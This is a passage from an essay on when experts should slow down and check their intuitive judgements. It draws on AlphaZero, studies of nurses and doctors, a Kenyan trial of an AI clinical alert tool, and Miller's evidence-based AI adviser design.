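A more serious difference is that AlphaZero can use the rules of chess to calculate the exact position that follows each move. The commander had to guess what would happen with the ladder belt and didn't foresee that the woman would slip through it. A program that simulates treating a patient would also have to guess. If its model of the disease is wrong, a longer search may only increase its confidence in the wrong treatment.

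AlphaZero's search also depends on the intuition it is supposed to check, because the same network suggests the moves and evaluates the positions at the end of each line. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, the search may overrate it too, unless it goes far enough to reach positions where the attack has failed. Similarly, a language model that reviews its own diagnosis could repeat its mistake. A blood test is a better check because its result doesn't depend on the first impression.

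AlphaZero's training also met Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition better than any physician's could. Its networks learned from 44 million games, each with a clear result. But each network's skill is narrow. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained on chess can't play Go well, though the same method can train a separate network to do so.

### When to start a slow check

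AlphaZero searches before every move, so it needs no rule for when to search. A hospital can't call a conference about every patient, and checking every case could do harm. Suppose a nurse's first judgement is wrong in 50 of 1,000 cases. A slow check corrects half of these errors but also changes 1 percent of her right answers to wrong ones. Checking every case then removes 25 errors and adds about 10. If her first judgement is wrong in only 10 cases, checking removes 5 errors and still adds about 10.

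A hospital therefore needs a way to pick out the cases where the first judgement is most likely to be wrong. The expert's own doubt may not be a reliable guide, because it can be absent when it is most needed. Mars (2026), in *Transitive Expert Error and Routing Problems in Complex AI Systems*, proposes that experts are especially at risk when a problem looks like the ones they know but has different causes. Their pattern recognition works as smoothly as usual, so they feel no doubt and see no reason to check.

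Some of the early signs that the nurses in Crandall and Getchell-Reiter's study used to spot infections in newborns were the opposite of the signs in adults. A nurse with 20 years on an adult ward might look at a sick infant, see nothing alarming, and feel sure that all was well, while a new nurse might follow the protocol and call a doctor.

Mars predicts that in such cases experts will do worse than novices, not just lose their advantage. It also argues that telling experts to think harder won't help, because they will reason from the same mistaken assumptions and find better arguments for the wrong answer. The paper is theoretical and presents no new experiments, but a researcher could easily test its prediction by giving experts and novices the same cases from just outside the experts' field and comparing their answers and confidence.

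Mars expects similar failures in AI systems that pass each question to one of several specialised models. Such a system may choose the wrong specialist because the question contains familiar words, or it may have no suitable specialist at all. Either way, it can give a confident but wrong answer. Mars suggests consulting several specialists and treating disagreement as a warning. Engineers can record which specialist the system chose, but they can't see which of a nurse's memories misled her. If all the models learned from the same misleading records, though, they may agree on a wrong answer.

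Ruoss's chess network needed a different kind of trigger. In overwhelmingly winning positions, it rated several moves about equally and sometimes switched between plans without finishing the game. The researchers added a rule that consulted Stockfish when the network gave each of its top five moves more than a 99 percent chance of winning. A trigger based on low confidence would have missed the problem because the network was confident in all of these moves.

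In *Augmenting Intuition*, Danry and Maes propose systems that prompt people to reflect only when an error seems likely, perhaps because the person is uncertain or disagrees with the machine. Such systems might also track a person's gaze or measure how much they sweat. Danry and Maes acknowledge that badly timed prompts could annoy people or miss serious errors. They also propose using AI to train better intuitions, so that a weak argument or a dangerous sign immediately feels wrong and people need fewer prompts.

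### A second opinion that speaks up

An outside trigger for slower review doesn't require the expert to feel any doubt. According to epocrates, a language model called AI Consult reads clinicians' notes as they type at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya and shows a green, yellow or red alert. Njeri, a clinician, told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a possible heart defect in an infant. A specialist confirmed the defect. Njeri says that on any other day she would have sent the child home.

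In a study of 39,849 visits, clinicians with an AI decision support tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors, according to OpenAI, which supplied the underlying model. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues then ran a randomised trial with 103 clinicians and 9,691 patients, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. Reviewers of 2,000 visits found more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans in the notes of clinicians who had the tool. The median visit took 11 minutes in both groups, and the model cost about four cents per patient.

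Better notes didn't clearly lead to better health. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 percent of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0 percent of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinicians and clinics, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23 percent, but chance could easily explain that result. With only about 100 failures in each group, the trial could have missed a modest benefit. The tool may also have improved clinicians' notes more than the care they gave, since their use of antibiotics and malaria drugs did not clearly change.

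The trial also shows that a well-timed warning isn't enough. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and rated 92 percent mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in about 20 percent of these cases and partly in another 57 percent. The panel thought the clinicians' decision about whether to follow the advice was justified in only 28 percent of cases.

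### Evidence for and against the expert's own answer

Clinicians might make better use of a machine that helped them test their own ideas. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, compares two imaginary advisers. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends the advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing, then gives you evidence for and against it. Miller argues that most AI advisers resemble Bluster, and that people tend to either ignore their advice or follow it even when it is wrong. Adding explanations often doesn't help, because many people don't read them closely.

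Miller sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that behaves like Prudence. It narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without recommending one. If the doctor suspects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows that the lesion's colour, scarring, occasional bleeding and position on the back support that diagnosis, and that its uneven shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can then ask about another diagnosis in the same way.

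This fits how Klein's experts work, since the doctor's intuition still supplies the first idea. Miller cites Rudolph's study of anaesthesiology residents. Residents who fixed on one explanation did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The residents who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. A tool like Prudence would supply that evidence even to a doctor who felt no need to look for it.

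Such a tool also avoids part of the problem with reconstructed reasons. Its evidence is about the patient, so the doctor can check whether the lesion has an uneven shape without knowing how the machine works. The doctor still has to trust that the tool hasn't left out anything important.

Miller proposes this design but doesn't test it, and admits that people who ignore explanations might ignore evidence too. In the most similar experiments Miller describes, people had to think about a decision before seeing the machine's advice. This made them slightly less likely to follow bad advice but didn't significantly improve their performance, and they liked it less than the alternatives. Most of this research involved ordinary people with little at stake, so experts might respond differently.

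A harder objection is that the machine may now diagnose better than the doctor, in which case withholding its diagnosis could lead to deaths. Miller accepts that recommendations may work better when an organisation makes decisions in large numbers, and intends the new design for people who have time to think and will be held responsible for the result. A hospital could also have the doctor commit to a diagnosis before seeing the machine's, so that both are available.

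When a physician must choose between two kidney patients, the tool could show how long each has waited and how many years each would probably gain. By Miller's own account, though, it would not help the physician decide how much each factor should matter.
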